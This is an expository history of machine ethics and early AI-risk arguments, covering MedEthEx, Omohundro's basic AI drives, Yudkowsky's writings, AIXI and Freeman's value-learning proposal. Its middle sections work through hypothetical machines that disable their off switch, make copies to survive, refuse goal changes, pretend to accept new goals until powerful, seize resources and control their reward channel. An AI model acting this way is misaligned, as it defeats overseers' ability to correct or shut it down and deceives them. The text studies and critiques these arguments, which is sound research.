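They chose medicine because ethicists agree more there than in most fields, and took their duties from *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. That book uses three of Ross's duties and adds respect for the patient's autonomy. Their program, MedEthEx, deals with a single kind of dilemma. A competent adult has refused a treatment that a doctor recommends. Should the doctor accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind? Three of the book's four duties matter:

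- *Avoiding harm.* An action scores +2 if it will probably prevent severe harm and −2 if it will probably let severe harm happen that the doctor could have prevented.
- *Doing good.* An action scores +2 if it will probably improve the patient's life significantly and −2 if the other action would have done so.
- *Respecting autonomy.* Trying again always scores −1. Accepting scores +2 if the doctor believes that the decision is fully autonomous and +1 otherwise. A fully autonomous patient understands the situation and isn't deciding because of outside pressure, pain or irrational fear.

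In the first training case, a patient has an infection that will probably kill him. An antibiotic would almost certainly cure it, but he refuses it because of long-standing religious beliefs. Trying again to change his mind scores +2, +2 and −1 on the three duties, and accepting his refusal scores −2, −2 and +2. The ethicists say the doctor must accept the refusal, because the decision is fully autonomous and concerns the patient's own body.

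The program learned from this case and three others. The scores are in the order harm, good, autonomy.

| The patient refuses | Try again | Accept | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| an antibiotic, for religious reasons | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | accept |
| a drug that only eases the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours about it | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | accept |
| chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | try again |
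| safe surgery for a disfiguring growth, apparently because he is depressed | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | try again |

Giving each duty a weight and adding up the scores, as Jeremy did, cannot produce all four answers, whatever the weights. In the chemotherapy case, trying again leads by 2 points on both harm and good, and accepting leads by 2 on autonomy. For trying again to win, the weights for harm and good together must exceed the weight for autonomy. In the antibiotic case, trying again leads by 4 points on both harm and good, and accepting leads by only 3 on autonomy. For accepting to win, the weight for autonomy must exceed the other two together, which contradicts the first requirement.

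The group used *inductive logic programming* instead, a method that learns logical rules from examples. They gave the program the four correct choices, and the same four with the actions swapped as examples of wrong choices. The program starts by assuming that any action is better than any other. It then adds and tightens conditions until they admit all the right choices and none of the wrong ones. It ended with four conditions, each a set of minimum leads. One action is better than the other if its lead meets every minimum in at least one row:

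| Lead on harm | Lead on good | Lead on autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| any | any | at least +3 |
| at least −1 | at least −3 | at least −1 |
| at least +1 | any | at least −2 |
| any | at least +3 | at least −2 |

Under the first row, the doctor must accept any fully autonomous refusal, because only a fully autonomous refusal makes accepting score 3 higher than challenging on autonomy. Anderson and colleagues state the full rule as a principle that the doctor should challenge a refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit.

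As a new case, suppose a woman refuses blood-pressure tablets because a neighbour has wrongly told her that they cause blindness. Without the tablets she will probably come to some harm, but taking them won't improve her daily life. Trying again to persuade her scores +1, 0 and −1, and accepting her refusal scores −1, 0 and +1. Subtracting the second set of scores from the first gives +2, 0 and −2, which meets the conditions in the third row, so the doctor should talk to her again.

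### What the rule leaves to the doctor

With three levels of harm, three of benefit, and a decision that either is or isn't fully autonomous, there are 18 possible cases. The program derived its rule from four of them, and the rule gave the right answer in the other 14. The Andersons believed nobody had stated this rule before, and saw it as evidence that machines could help ethicists find principles.

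This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the correct answers came from a textbook by two bioethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from the team's own ethicist, so nobody independent checked the rule. People also make most of the moral judgements before the program starts. If the doctor decides that the religious patient's refusal is not fully autonomous, the score for accepting it drops from +2 to +1, and MedEthEx recommends trying again. The program asks questions to help the user with the scoring, but people still have to decide whether a belief is the patient's own or the product of pressure, which is the question doctors are most likely to disagree about.

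Anderson and colleagues acknowledged some of this. They said a program could learn a principle only where experts agreed, and gave this as one reason to start with an adviser, which can pass hard cases back to its user. An adviser also needs to cover only a few kinds of situation, people can supply the facts it lacks, and the public would probably accept it more readily than a machine that acts on its own.

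The Andersons took a step towards such a machine in EthEl, a program for the care of elderly people. It uses the same rule to decide when to remind a patient to take a medicine and when to report a refusal. A doctor enters how much harm a missed dose could do and how many hours that harm would take to develop. The harm scores rise as the hours pass, until the rule favours calling the doctor. The Andersons listed no input for the patient's reasons, although the rule had originally depended on them. MedEthEx never got past an early prototype.

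### The 2005 symposium

The Andersons co-chaired an AAAI symposium on machine ethics in the autumn of 2005. It included their own work on duties, Guarini's neural network, tools for comparing an ethical problem with earlier cases, and a proposal by Selmer Bringsjord and his colleagues to use *deontic logic*, the formal logic of obligation and permission. Bringsjord's group wanted a proof that a robot would take only permitted actions and every obligatory one, but they left open which actions those should be. Weld and Etzioni had offered a similar assurance for their softbot in 1994, which also depended on someone writing the right constraints.

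Hibbard is the clearest link with the debates on SL4. He submitted his essay on regulating the motives of superintelligent machines to the symposium. The Singularity Institute responded to the field in detail four years later.

### Designs for limited machines

Three of the institute's visiting fellows, Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, presented *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence* (2009) at a conference on computing and philosophy in Tokyo in October 2009. They borrowed a distinction from the AI researcher Gary Drescher. A *situation-action machine* has rules for what to do in particular situations, and its goals are only implicit in those rules. A *choice machine* has a utility function and picks whichever action it expects to serve that function best. A situation-action machine can behave well as long as its circumstances resemble those its designers had in mind.

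Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton argued that machine ethicists relied on four such circumstances, none of which need hold for a superintelligence:

- *The machine can't change its own design.* If it can, it also has to be a machine that doesn't want to replace its goals with different ones.
- *People are more powerful than the machine.* They can then give it reasons to cooperate. A machine that could impose its will would have to want what people want for its own sake.
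- *Designers can test it in conditions like those in which it will work.* As a machine becomes more capable, its knowledge, options and incentives change, and motives that used to produce harmless behaviour may produce a catastrophe.
- *Development is gradual, and people supervise it.* A sudden jump in intelligence could leave the machine free to pursue whatever goals it had at the time.

One of MedEthEx's scores depends on an unstated assumption of this kind. Trying again loses only one point for autonomy because a doctor who tries again can only talk, and the patient can still say no. If a machine that could talk anyone into anything followed the same rule, every patient whose refusal it challenged under the rule would end up consenting, and the machine would have followed the rule exactly. The ethicists' answers to the 18 cases wouldn't reveal the problem, because all the cases involved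 an ordinary doctor.

Shulman and colleagues concluded that a superintelligence would have to be close to a choice machine, with values that fully reflect those of humanity. They admitted that this is hard, because people can't observe the causes of their own moral intuitions. They offered no design, and their requirement restated the problem that Coherent Extrapolated Volition was meant to solve.

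Programming the machine with an established theory wouldn't meet the requirement either. In a companion paper, *Which consequentialism?*, the same three pointed out that theories which judge actions by their consequences have many "free variables" on which people's intuitions conflict, such as whether to add up people's happiness or average it. They advised drawing on moral psychology, the study of how people make moral judgements.

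Muehlhauser and Helm, also of the Singularity Institute, later developed the objection with a thought experiment. An all-powerful genie will return in fifty years and enforce, literally and for ever, whatever moral theory it is given. If told to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with tiny minds that repeat one pleasant experience. If told to minimise suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. If told to satisfy people's desires, it may find it easiest to rewire them all to want nothing except to lie on the ground. Jeremy is just as literal, but its user can read the recommendation to kill a healthy person and ignore it.

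### Why start with trains

In 2006, Allen, Wallach and Smit explained why they worked on present systems. They wrote that "we're not futurists" and that they did not know whether the obstacles to full AI were real or only apparent. They preferred to follow the small steps by which existing machines were coming to make decisions that matter. Allen had recently driven from Texas to California, where a petrol pump rejected his credit card because a computer had flagged the purchase as suspicious. A phone call to a person resolved the problem. They asked how people would feel if an automated medical system refused someone they loved a life-saving operation.

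This is a good reason to work on such systems, and Shulman and colleagues agreed that the field's assumptions suited the near future. The dispute was over whether anyone also needed to start on the more distant problem. Allen and colleagues dismissed the idea that robots would enslave or exterminate people as science fiction, but gave little support beyond the observation that people have always adapted to their technology. In *The Future of Moral Machines*, Allen (2011) was still sceptical about the Singularity and complained that many who expected it took for granted that intelligence is fundamentally computational.

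Shulman and colleagues argued that superintelligence would have such large effects that even a low probability of it justified early research. They added that the research might take a long time and that nobody knew when its results would be needed. Allen, Wallach and Smit said they didn't know whether the obstacles to full AI were real, a position that offers no obvious answer to this argument.

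## Omohundro's basic AI drives and Yudkowsky's risk chapter, 2006 to 2009

Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton thought that even a low probability of superintelligence justified early research. Their case is stronger if a very capable machine would be dangerous even with a harmless-sounding goal. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist at Self-Aware Systems in Palo Alto, argued that almost any such machine would be dangerous unless its designers took precautions.

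In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), Omohundro argued that self-improving machines converge on a design taken from microeconomics. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he listed the tendencies he expected these machines to share, which he called drives because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Yudkowsky had named some of the same tendencies in 2001, as subgoals that help with almost any supergoal, but Omohundro derived them from the theory of rational choice.

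Omohundro's example was a robot that plays chess. When he presented the paper in Memphis in March 2008, he warned that without very careful design the robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess" (transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk*, 2009). He assumed only that the robot takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal, whether it is a neural network, a theorem prover or something else.

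### Improving itself and becoming rational

Suppose the robot wins five games a day and expects to play for 1,000 days. If it spent one day rewriting its code, winning nothing that day but six games a day afterwards, it would win 999 × 6 = 5,994 games instead of 5,000. The gain is large because a change to the robot's software affects everything it does later. A botched change would do lasting damage for the same reason, so Omohundro expected such machines to study themselves closely before changing anything.

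Omohundro considered two ways to stop self-improvement and thought both would fail. Designers could block the robot's access to its code, but a capable machine would treat the barrier as another problem to solve. They could also give it an aversion to changing its code, but it might then build a second machine to do the improved thinking, or add a new layer of software on top of the old one. The second argument is weaker, because a robot that disliked becoming more capable by any route would have no reason to look for a workaround. Omohundro's workarounds appear only if the designers define the aversion too narrowly, though Weld and Etzioni's experience with hand-written constraints suggests they easily could.

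The robot also has a reason to make its preferences consistent. Omohundro imagined someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If each trip costs $10, this person will pay to go from Chicago to New York, then to Memphis, then back to Chicago, and will have spent $30 to end up where they started. A competitor who noticed these preferences could profit by selling them the same trips repeatedly.

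The *expected utility theorem*, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s, describes how to avoid such losses. In Omohundro's version, an agent is open to exploitation unless it behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. Competition in markets and in nature removes only the irrational habits that some rival is already exploiting. A machine that can inspect its own code could look for every weakness in advance, and Omohundro thought it would remove them all if doing so didn't take too many resources. It would also have reason to write its goal down explicitly as a utility function, so that its future versions would still serve that goal when they rewrote themselves.

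### Keeping its goal

Once the robot has a utility function, it has a reason to protect that function. Because it values only chess wins, it would have reason to refuse hardware that plays three times as fast if it had to accept a new goal in exchange.

| Option | Chess wins | Checkers wins | Score by the robot's present goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the goal and the old hardware | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
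| Accept checkers as its only goal, with fast hardware | 0 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Accept both games as goals, with fast hardware | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |

The robot has to decide whether to switch to checkers while it still values chess, so it sees no value in the switch, even though it would value its 3,000 wins highly afterwards. Greater intelligence would only make it better at predicting this result.

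The third row shows that an agent may give up part of its goal in exchange for enough hardware. It would do even better, with 3,000 chess wins, if it took the hardware and only pretended to change. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues warned in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010) that unsafe machines might use this kind of deception, imitating benevolence until they were powerful, because people would destroy a machine that showed its real goals too early.

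Omohundro allowed three exceptions, which all arise because a machine has to store its utility function in some physical form:

- The function may refer to itself. If a machine's utility is the length of time for which its stored function equals zero, it scores highest by overwriting the function it started with.
- The function may take up a lot of storage. The machine might then delete parts that it never expects to use.
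- A new goal may deter an enemy. Omohundro credited this case to Carl Shulman.

He thought designers were unlikely to build the first kind of machine and called the third exception the most interesting. Suppose a rival could steal a computer on which the robot would win 100 games, and the robot would lose another 50 by retaliating. A robot that values only chess will not retaliate, so the rival can steal safely. If the robot rewrites itself to value revenge and shows the rival its new code, the rival may leave the computer alone. The robot has changed its goal to win more games, which was its original goal. If the rival steals the computer anyway, the robot retaliates and loses 150 games in total.

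### Counterfeit utility, survival and resources

The robot presumably keeps a count of its wins in memory, like the bottle factory's crate counter. Omohundro thought the robot would have no use for a false count if its designers wrote the utility function in terms of games won in the world. It would then have a reason to guard against any change that made it value the count, just as it guards against a conversion to checkers. Rationality alone doesn't provide this protection, because a perfectly rational machine whose utility function referred to the count would immediately tamper with its memory.

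The robot has reason to protect itself even if it doesn't fear death. If it expects 1,000 more wins and someone turns it off, it gets none of them. Suppose it could disable the off switch by giving up 20 of those wins. It gains by doing so whenever the chance of being turned off is above 2%. Copies would also help. If the robot runs on three machines in different places, each with an independent 10% chance of destruction, the chance of losing all three is 1 in 1,000. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that a machine with copies would still have reason to preserve itself, because it can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of any copy's.

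The last drive is to acquire resources and use them efficiently. In the 2013 version, the robot looks for money to buy chess books and hire tutors. Nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more space, time, matter and energy, and a machine whose only goal is chess has no reason to avoid taking them from others. The 2010 paper by Yudkowsky and colleagues attributed the resulting danger to indifference rather than malice. People need energy and materials to live, and a machine might leave them without enough by using these for its own goal.

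Omohundro's proposed solutions were much less developed than his account of the problem. In 2007 he had asked how people could ensure that the technology "acts in alignment with our values". He answered that they could influence both the design of the first systems and the society in which these would operate, and that they would need to be clear about which values they cherished most. He ended the Memphis talk by recommending that designers include human values as well as intelligence, but did not explain how.

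### Picturing machines as people

Yudkowsky had already written his own account of the danger, in which he also warned against general predictions like Omohundro's. In *Two draft papers*, a June message to several mailing lists, Yudkowsky (2006) called the draft the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and asked people to redirect any links from *Creating Friendly AI* to it. The finished chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković.

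In the August 2006 draft, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that the greatest danger of AI was that people conclude too early that they understand it. People understand each other by imagining themselves in the other's place, which works because human brains are so alike. One cause of the mistake is that they do the same with things that aren't human, often without noticing. He described an experiment by Barrett and Keil in which people who firmly believed that God could attend to many events at once retold stories as if God were in one place doing one thing at a time. Another group heard similar stories about an imaginary supercomputer called Uncomp and also pictured it as human, though less so.

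His other example came from old science-fiction magazines, whose covers showed insect-like monsters carrying off women in torn dresses. The artist had not asked what a giant insect would find attractive. An insect that likes hard shells has no reason to re-engineer itself to like soft skin, even if it is advanced enough to do so. The artist might defend the cover by assuming that it would, and people make a similar mistake when they expect an intelligent machine to give up a goal they find stupid.

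Yudkowsky also named the *Giant Cheesecake Fallacy*, the mistake of assuming that a machine will do something because it can. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but it doesn't follow that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes, because the machine would also need a motive to bake them. The same mistake appears in arguments that a machine will destroy humanity, or cure diseases, because it could.

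Yudkowsky told readers to resist claims about what all AIs will want, since two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia. Omohundro made claims about almost all sufficiently powerful AIs. The two positions are compatible if Omohundro's drives concern only the means to an AI's goals. Yudkowsky compared a powerful optimiser to a friend driving him to the airport through a strange city, where he can't predict the turns but knows the destination. Omohundro in effect claimed that some stops, such as the petrol station, are on the way to nearly every destination, though whether a driver needs to stop for petrol depends on the length of the trip and how much is already in the tank.

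### Two ways to fail

Yudkowsky divided failures to build Friendly AI into two overlapping categories. In a *technical failure*, the code doesn't do what its makers think it does. In a *philosophical failure*, they build what they intended, but it was the wrong thing to build and helps nobody.

His example of philosophical failure was a group of well-meaning programmers who build a machine to bring about communism. They predict that communism will make people happier and better off, but they may be wrong. A machine whose goal is people's welfare could detect the bad results and try something else, whereas one whose goal is communism would carry on regardless, like the Dexters' machine with "drive on the right" as its goal.

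Yudkowsky used Hibbard's plan and the tiny smiling faces as his example of technical failure. The example is awkward because *Magical Categories* shows, with its forced smiles, that the plan also fails philosophically. Yudkowsky admitted that the border between technical and philosophical failure was thin, and thought that people usually need technical understanding to see what is wrong with a goal.

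Yudkowsky also answered the common objection that no goal could last because a machine that can rewrite its code can remove any restraint. He replied that the ability to change its goals doesn't give a machine a motive to do so. He would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently doesn't want people to die. Omohundro argued that AIs would tend to preserve their goals and saw this as a hazard, but Yudkowsky, like Bostrom in 2003, saw it as a basis for hope.

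A machine could still change its goal by accident. If it makes a million changes to its code and each has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the goal, the goal has about a 37% chance of surviving them all. If the risk per change is one in a billion, the goal's chance of surviving rises to 99.9%. Yudkowsky cited the method engineers use to check computer chips with 155 million transistors. A person guides a theorem prover through a formal proof, and a simple program verifies every step, so a very long proof is as reliable as a short one. He suggested that an advanced machine might both guide and check such proofs when it rewrites itself.

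This was a direction for research rather than a method. A proof shows that the new code meets a stated specification. The specification for a chip that multiplies is short and uncontroversial, but nobody had one for Friendliness. The 2010 paper also limited the promise to what a machine is trying to do. Someone who inspects Deep Blue can see that it searches for winning positions, but not whether it will beat Garry Kasparov.

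### Why the goal has to come first

Yudkowsky argued for early work on the grounds that AI ability might jump suddenly. He compared a self-improving machine to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's group built in Chicago in 1942 by slowly piling up uranium and graphite. A nuclear reaction dies out if each fission causes fewer than one further fission on average, but grows by itself if the average is above one.

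The same arithmetic applies if each improvement to a machine leads on average to *k* more. One initial improvement produces 1 + k + k² + … in total, which is 1/(1 − k) when k is below 1. The total is about 1,667 improvements when k = 0.9994 and has no limit when k = 1.0006. Researchers could work for years with little progress and then, after one more small step, have a machine that improves faster than they can follow.

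The analogy shows that slow research doesn't guarantee that the machine will improve slowly, but it doesn't show that k would ever exceed one or stay above it. Improvements may get harder as the machine uses up the easy ones, as the 2010 paper acknowledged. Yudkowsky assumed large jumps partly because he thought them likely and partly as a safety margin.

If a jump is possible, people can't wait until they have AI to work out its goals, because the theory would take years to develop. They also can't count on monitoring the machine or rewriting it against its will. Yudkowsky also worried that faster computers make AI easier to build by brute force, with less understanding of how it works, but do nothing obvious to make it Friendly. He wrote that it was acceptable to fail at both AI and Friendly AI, or to succeed at both, but not to succeed only at AI.

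### Values too complex for a formula

Between 2007 and 2009, Yudkowsky wrote a series of essays on the blog Overcoming Bias that argued against the hope that a goal that has to be right beforehand could be simple enough to write down.

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, so the user asks for her to be far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. The user could add that she must be alive, but she might then survive with terrible injuries, and each added condition still leaves others unstated. A firefighter needs no such list because he already shares most of the user's values. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe unless it includes the whole of human morality.

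In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky explained why morality is so complicated. Natural selection favoured only the spread of genes, but it achieved this by giving people many separate desires, including desires for food, friendship and beauty. People now want these things for their own sake, and no single principle sums them up.

*Value Is Fragile* (2009) added that leaving out one value could ruin the rest. Yudkowsky imagined a mind with nearly every human value but no sense of boredom. Such a mind might find one excellent experience and repeat it forever.

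Whether an omission does this much damage depends on how the values combine and how powerful the machine is. Suppose a machine has ten units of effort to divide between a person's comfort and the variety in her life, and her welfare is the product of the two. An even split gives 5 × 5 = 25. If the designers specify only comfort, a weak machine that can shift one unit leaves her with 6 × 4 = 24, a loss she may not notice. A powerful machine that can shift everything leaves her with 10 × 0 = 0. But if her welfare is the sum, it is 10 in every case and the omission does no harm. Yudkowsky's examples make it plausible that some human values combine by multiplication, but they don't establish that most do.

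### Do the drives follow from rationality?

*AI prediction case study 5*, a post on LessWrong, judges that Omohundro gave strong evidence that machines *could* have these drives, but that he needed more assumptions to show that they generally *would*. It questions whether the expected utility theorem supports the prediction that machines will rewrite their goals as utility functions. The theorem describes what an agent must do to avoid exploitation, but there are often easier ways to avoid it than rewriting goals. The traveller between Memphis, New York and Chicago, for example, could refuse to pay for a third ticket.

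The theorem also puts very few limits on what an agent values. Someone who enjoys travelling and pays $30 for a round trip hasn't wasted the money. A robot that cared only about winning today's game could be perfectly rational and still let anyone turn it off tonight. Omohundro's argument that a machine will resist shutdown requires the machine to have a goal that extends into the future, foresee the shutdown, and have a worthwhile way to prevent it. These conditions are plausible for a machine built to run long projects, but they don't follow from rationality.

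Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), from a project at Utrecht University, rejects the chess example. It argues that a chess program only searches through legal moves, and its goal has no meaning outside that search. With more computing power it would search deeper, but stealing a computer would never be among its options. This is correct about ordinary chess programs and a fair criticism of the example, which Omohundro chose for its shock value. But he had defined his robot as something that takes actions in the world, and the objection does not hold for a program that plans over the same world that contains its hardware and its owners.

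Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, restated the argument more cautiously. He argued that some intermediate aims are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He called this the *instrumental convergence thesis*. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, pointing out that people file tax returns without having a drive to do so. He also added to the list of reasons an agent might change its own goal, such as others' preferences about what that goal should be. In his companion *orthogonality thesis*, he argued that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on what it ultimately wants. This implies that even a very intelligent machine need not be good, but it doesn't show that a bad goal is likely.

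The larger argument remains controversial. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made it again for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*, a response from the University of Texas, argues that contingencies in their case badly weaken it. Its writers consider themselves qualified to assess only the book's claims about why people ignore coming disasters, so their verdict is weak evidence about whether machines would have the drives.

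### Complex values and a machine that learns

The argument of the complexity essays is strongest against goals that people write by hand. In their 2010 paper, Yudkowsky and colleagues suggested that the solution might be a machine that learns human values by watching people, asking them questions or scanning their brains. A critic could then ask why complexity matters at all, since a machine capable of threatening humanity would have mastered many complicated subjects and could presumably learn human values too.

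The reply, which Hibbard's critics had already given, is that a machine can understand what people want without acting on it. An Outcome Pump that understood perfectly how much its user loved her would still blow up the building, because the wish mentions only distance. On this view, the values are too complex for designers to type in, so designers have to give the machine the goal of serving whatever values it finds. That goal might be fairly short even though the values are not.

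Omohundro's argument implies that a machine's makers would have to give it the goal of learning their values before it was capable enough to refuse. A machine that already had some other goal would assess this new one just as the robot assessed checkers, however well it understood what people wanted.

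## From Freeman's 2007 algorithm to Dewey's value learners, 2011

To give a machine the goal of learning people's values, someone must first state that goal in a form a program can follow, which Coherent Extrapolated Volition did not do. In 2007 Tim Freeman, a member of SL4, proposed an algorithm that infers what people want and weighs one person's wishes against another's. In 2011 Daniel Dewey of the Singularity Institute wrote down how a machine should act while it is unsure which values are right. Dewey started from AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal reinforcement learner, and Freeman's algorithm resembles it.

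### AIXI

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Marcus Hutter (2003), a computer scientist then working in Switzerland, presented AIXI as the best possible reinforcement learner given unlimited computation. In each cycle, the agent acts and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The agent aims to maximize the sum of its rewards up to some final cycle.

If the agent knew exactly how the environment responds, it could in principle try out every plan and pick the best. AIXI doesn't know, so it considers every computer program that might be its environment. It throws out the programs that would have produced different inputs from the ones it has received, and gives each remaining program, q, a weight that depends on its length in bits:

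Value of a plan = Σ 2^(−length of q) × (total reward the plan earns if q is the environment)

Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so AIXI gives more weight to simpler explanations. Suppose a machine has pulled a lever three times and received a reward each time. A 10-bit program in which the lever always gives a reward fits this history, and so does a 13-bit program in which it gives three rewards and then stops. The first has 2³ = 8 times the weight of the second. If these were the only candidates, the machine would assign an 8 in 9 chance to a reward on the next pull.

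Hutter argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. But no computer can run it, because no procedure can determine what every possible program would output. He also described a version, AIXI*tl*, that does better than any other agent whose program is at most *l* bits long and takes at most *t* steps per cycle. It needs about t × 2ˡ steps. For programs of 1,000 bits, the length of one long sentence, that is t multiplied by a number with more than 300 digits.

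Hutter wrote that the goal of AI systems "should be to be useful to humans". He expected people to be the part of the environment that hands out the rewards, and so to "dictate what is good and what is wrong". But his formula contains nothing about people and adds up rewards from any source. According to LessWrong (2020), Yudkowsky argued on SL4 in January 2005 that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and then stop doing what its users were trying to train it to do.

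### Explaining everybody at once

Freeman called his paper "Using Compassion and Respect to Motivate an Artificial Intelligence", a title he conceded was horrible, and published program code with it. In *UCaRtMaAI paper*, an SL4 message of 21 November, Freeman (2007) explained the method while answering objections from Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography.

Freeman's machine looks for simple explanations of people, much as AIXI looks for simple explanations of its inputs. Each explanation has to cover people's beliefs, goals and behaviour together. This can keep the machine from reading mistakes as preferences, which inverse reinforcement learning does if it assumes that people always act optimally. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. He may want the diamond and have a false belief about where it is, or he may want an empty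 box and know that box A is empty. Both explanations fit his request, but the machine has to explain everyone it has observed, and many people make an effort to get diamonds while almost nobody does so for empty boxes. An explanation that gives Fred an ordinary desire and a false belief is therefore shorter overall than one that gives him an unusual desire.

Freeman weighted the explanations with the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's *speed prior*, which gives less weight to explanations that are longer or take more time to compute. If two explanations are the same length, the one that takes twice as long to run gets about half the weight. Unlike AIXI's weights, these can be computed, but far too slowly to be practical for a world with people in it.

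The simplest explanation of a person's behaviour may not separate beliefs from goals in the way people would recognise. "Fred wants to do exactly what he does" fits everything Fred has ever done. A good theory of Fred's behaviour would be much shorter than a list of his actions, but adding this trivial goal to the theory makes it hardly any longer, so ruling the goal out requires some criterion besides simplicity.

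Dai raised a different difficulty. If a man tells a machine, "Please get an apple for me," the machine can learn what he wants from this only if it knows what he expected to happen when he said it. That expectation depends on what he thinks the machine will do, which depends on what he thinks the machine believes about his expectations, and so on without end.

Freeman answered that the loop stops early. Each candidate explanation includes a model of the man's beliefs, which outputs what he thinks the machine will do, and the machine's reasoning stops there. If the man reasons about what the machine thinks he thinks, this happens inside the model of his beliefs, and the preference for simple models keeps it short. The reply seems adequate, since people rarely carry such reasoning beyond a step or two. Freeman could not tell Dai which shop the machine would go to, because that depended on how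 this man and others had behaved in the past, and Freeman didn't have "enough brainpower to run the AI's algorithm".

### From 0 to 1023

Once the machine has inferred everyone's utilities, it maximises a weighted average of them. Dai objected that such an average has no definite meaning. Doubling every number in a person's utility function, or adding 50 to each, doesn't change the person's choices. Behaviour therefore can't show which set of numbers is right, but the average depends on which set is used.

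Freeman's solution was to make every utility a whole number within fixed limits, for example from 0 to 1023, the range that ten bits can store. An explanation that needs a number outside this range fails, and the machine ignores it.

Suppose a machine has one free afternoon. It can repair Ann's heating or mend Ben's bicycle, and it gives the two people equal weight.

| Action | Ann | Ben | Average |
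|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the heating | 800 | 400 | 600 |
| Mend the bicycle | 550 | 600 | 575 |

The machine repairs the heating. If an explanation doubled Ben's numbers, the bicycle would be worth 1,200 to him, and the limits would rule that explanation out. Multiplying his numbers by 1.5 would give 600 and 900, which are both within the limits. The averages would then be 700 for the heating and 725 for the bicycle, so the machine would repair the bicycle instead, even though Ben behaves identically in both cases. The limits rule out some scales but leave more than one, so the machine's choice can still depend on which remaining scale it uses.

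Freeman also argued that people compare utilities all the time. He wanted to stay alive the next day, Dai probably wanted to eat dinner, and Freeman thought everyone would agree which desire was greater. He reasoned that if human brains can make such comparisons, some algorithm can too. This is plausible, but the algorithm people use need not be the one in his paper. It may also differ from person to person, and then the designers would have to choose whose comparisons to use.

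According to List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, economists have generally thought such comparisons impossible because no evidence could settle them. List agreed that even the strongest evidence leaves them open, but argued that there are ways to settle them that aren't arbitrary. In this light, Freeman's fixed range is best understood as a moral decision, and a fairly egalitarian one, that no one's best outcome should count for more than anyone else's, though he presented it as arithmetic.

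The decision has a strange consequence, which Freeman worked through some years later in an online discussion, using a scale from 0 to 1. Alice is obsessed with a cookie. She rates getting everything she wants at 1, going without the cookie at 0.1, and dying at 0.05. Her obsession takes up so much of her scale that she rates a life without the cookie only 0.05 above death. Bob finds her irritating and would rate the world 0.1 higher if she died. If there are no cookies left, a machine that adds up their utilities kills Alice, because Bob gains more from her death than she loses.

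### Compassion and respect

Freeman's paper contained a safeguard that would protect Alice. The machine has two weights for each person. The *compassion* coefficient multiplies any benefit the person gets from an action, and the *respect* coefficient multiplies any harm. Joshua Fox, another SL4 member, asked why one weight would not be enough for both.

Freeman (2007), in *Compassion vs Respect; Exponential discounting of utility*, answered that a machine that gave equal weight to compassion and respect would behave like Robin Hood, taking money or internal organs from one person whenever another needed them slightly more. People who stood to lose would want to get rid of the machine, and Freeman wanted the vast majority to be no worse off for its existence. Freeman therefore argued that respect should have more weight than compassion. If the difference were too large, the machine would do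 almost nothing, because nearly every action harms someone a little. A machine that breathed oxygen and had respect but no compassion would probably kill itself to leave more oxygen for others.

Freeman guessed that respect should have about ten times the weight of compassion. Suppose the machine could take a coat from Ann, who would lose 100 points, and give it to Ben, who would gain 130. With equal weights, the result is 130 − 100 = +30, so the machine takes the coat. If respect has ten times the weight, the result is 130 − 10 × 100 = −870, so it doesn't. In Alice's case, the same weighting gives 0.1 − 10 × 0.05 = −0.4, so the machine lets her live.

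The ratio also has an upper limit, because Freeman wanted the machine to prevent most violent crime. Suppose a mugger would gain 50 points and his victim would lose 600. Compared with doing nothing, stopping him helps the victim by 600 points and harms the mugger by 50. At a ratio of 10, the result is 600 − 10 × 50 = +100, so the machine steps in. At any ratio above 12, it would let the mugging go ahead. Freeman proposed to find the right figure by showing the machine videos of violent crimes and having it estimate what the victims lost and the attackers gained.

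This makes the rule depend on how much the attacker enjoys the crime. A mugger who would gain 100 points could rob the same victim without interference. Ordinary morality generally treats harming people as worse than failing to help them, and the two weights reflect this, but they leave out the judgement that some gains should not count at all.

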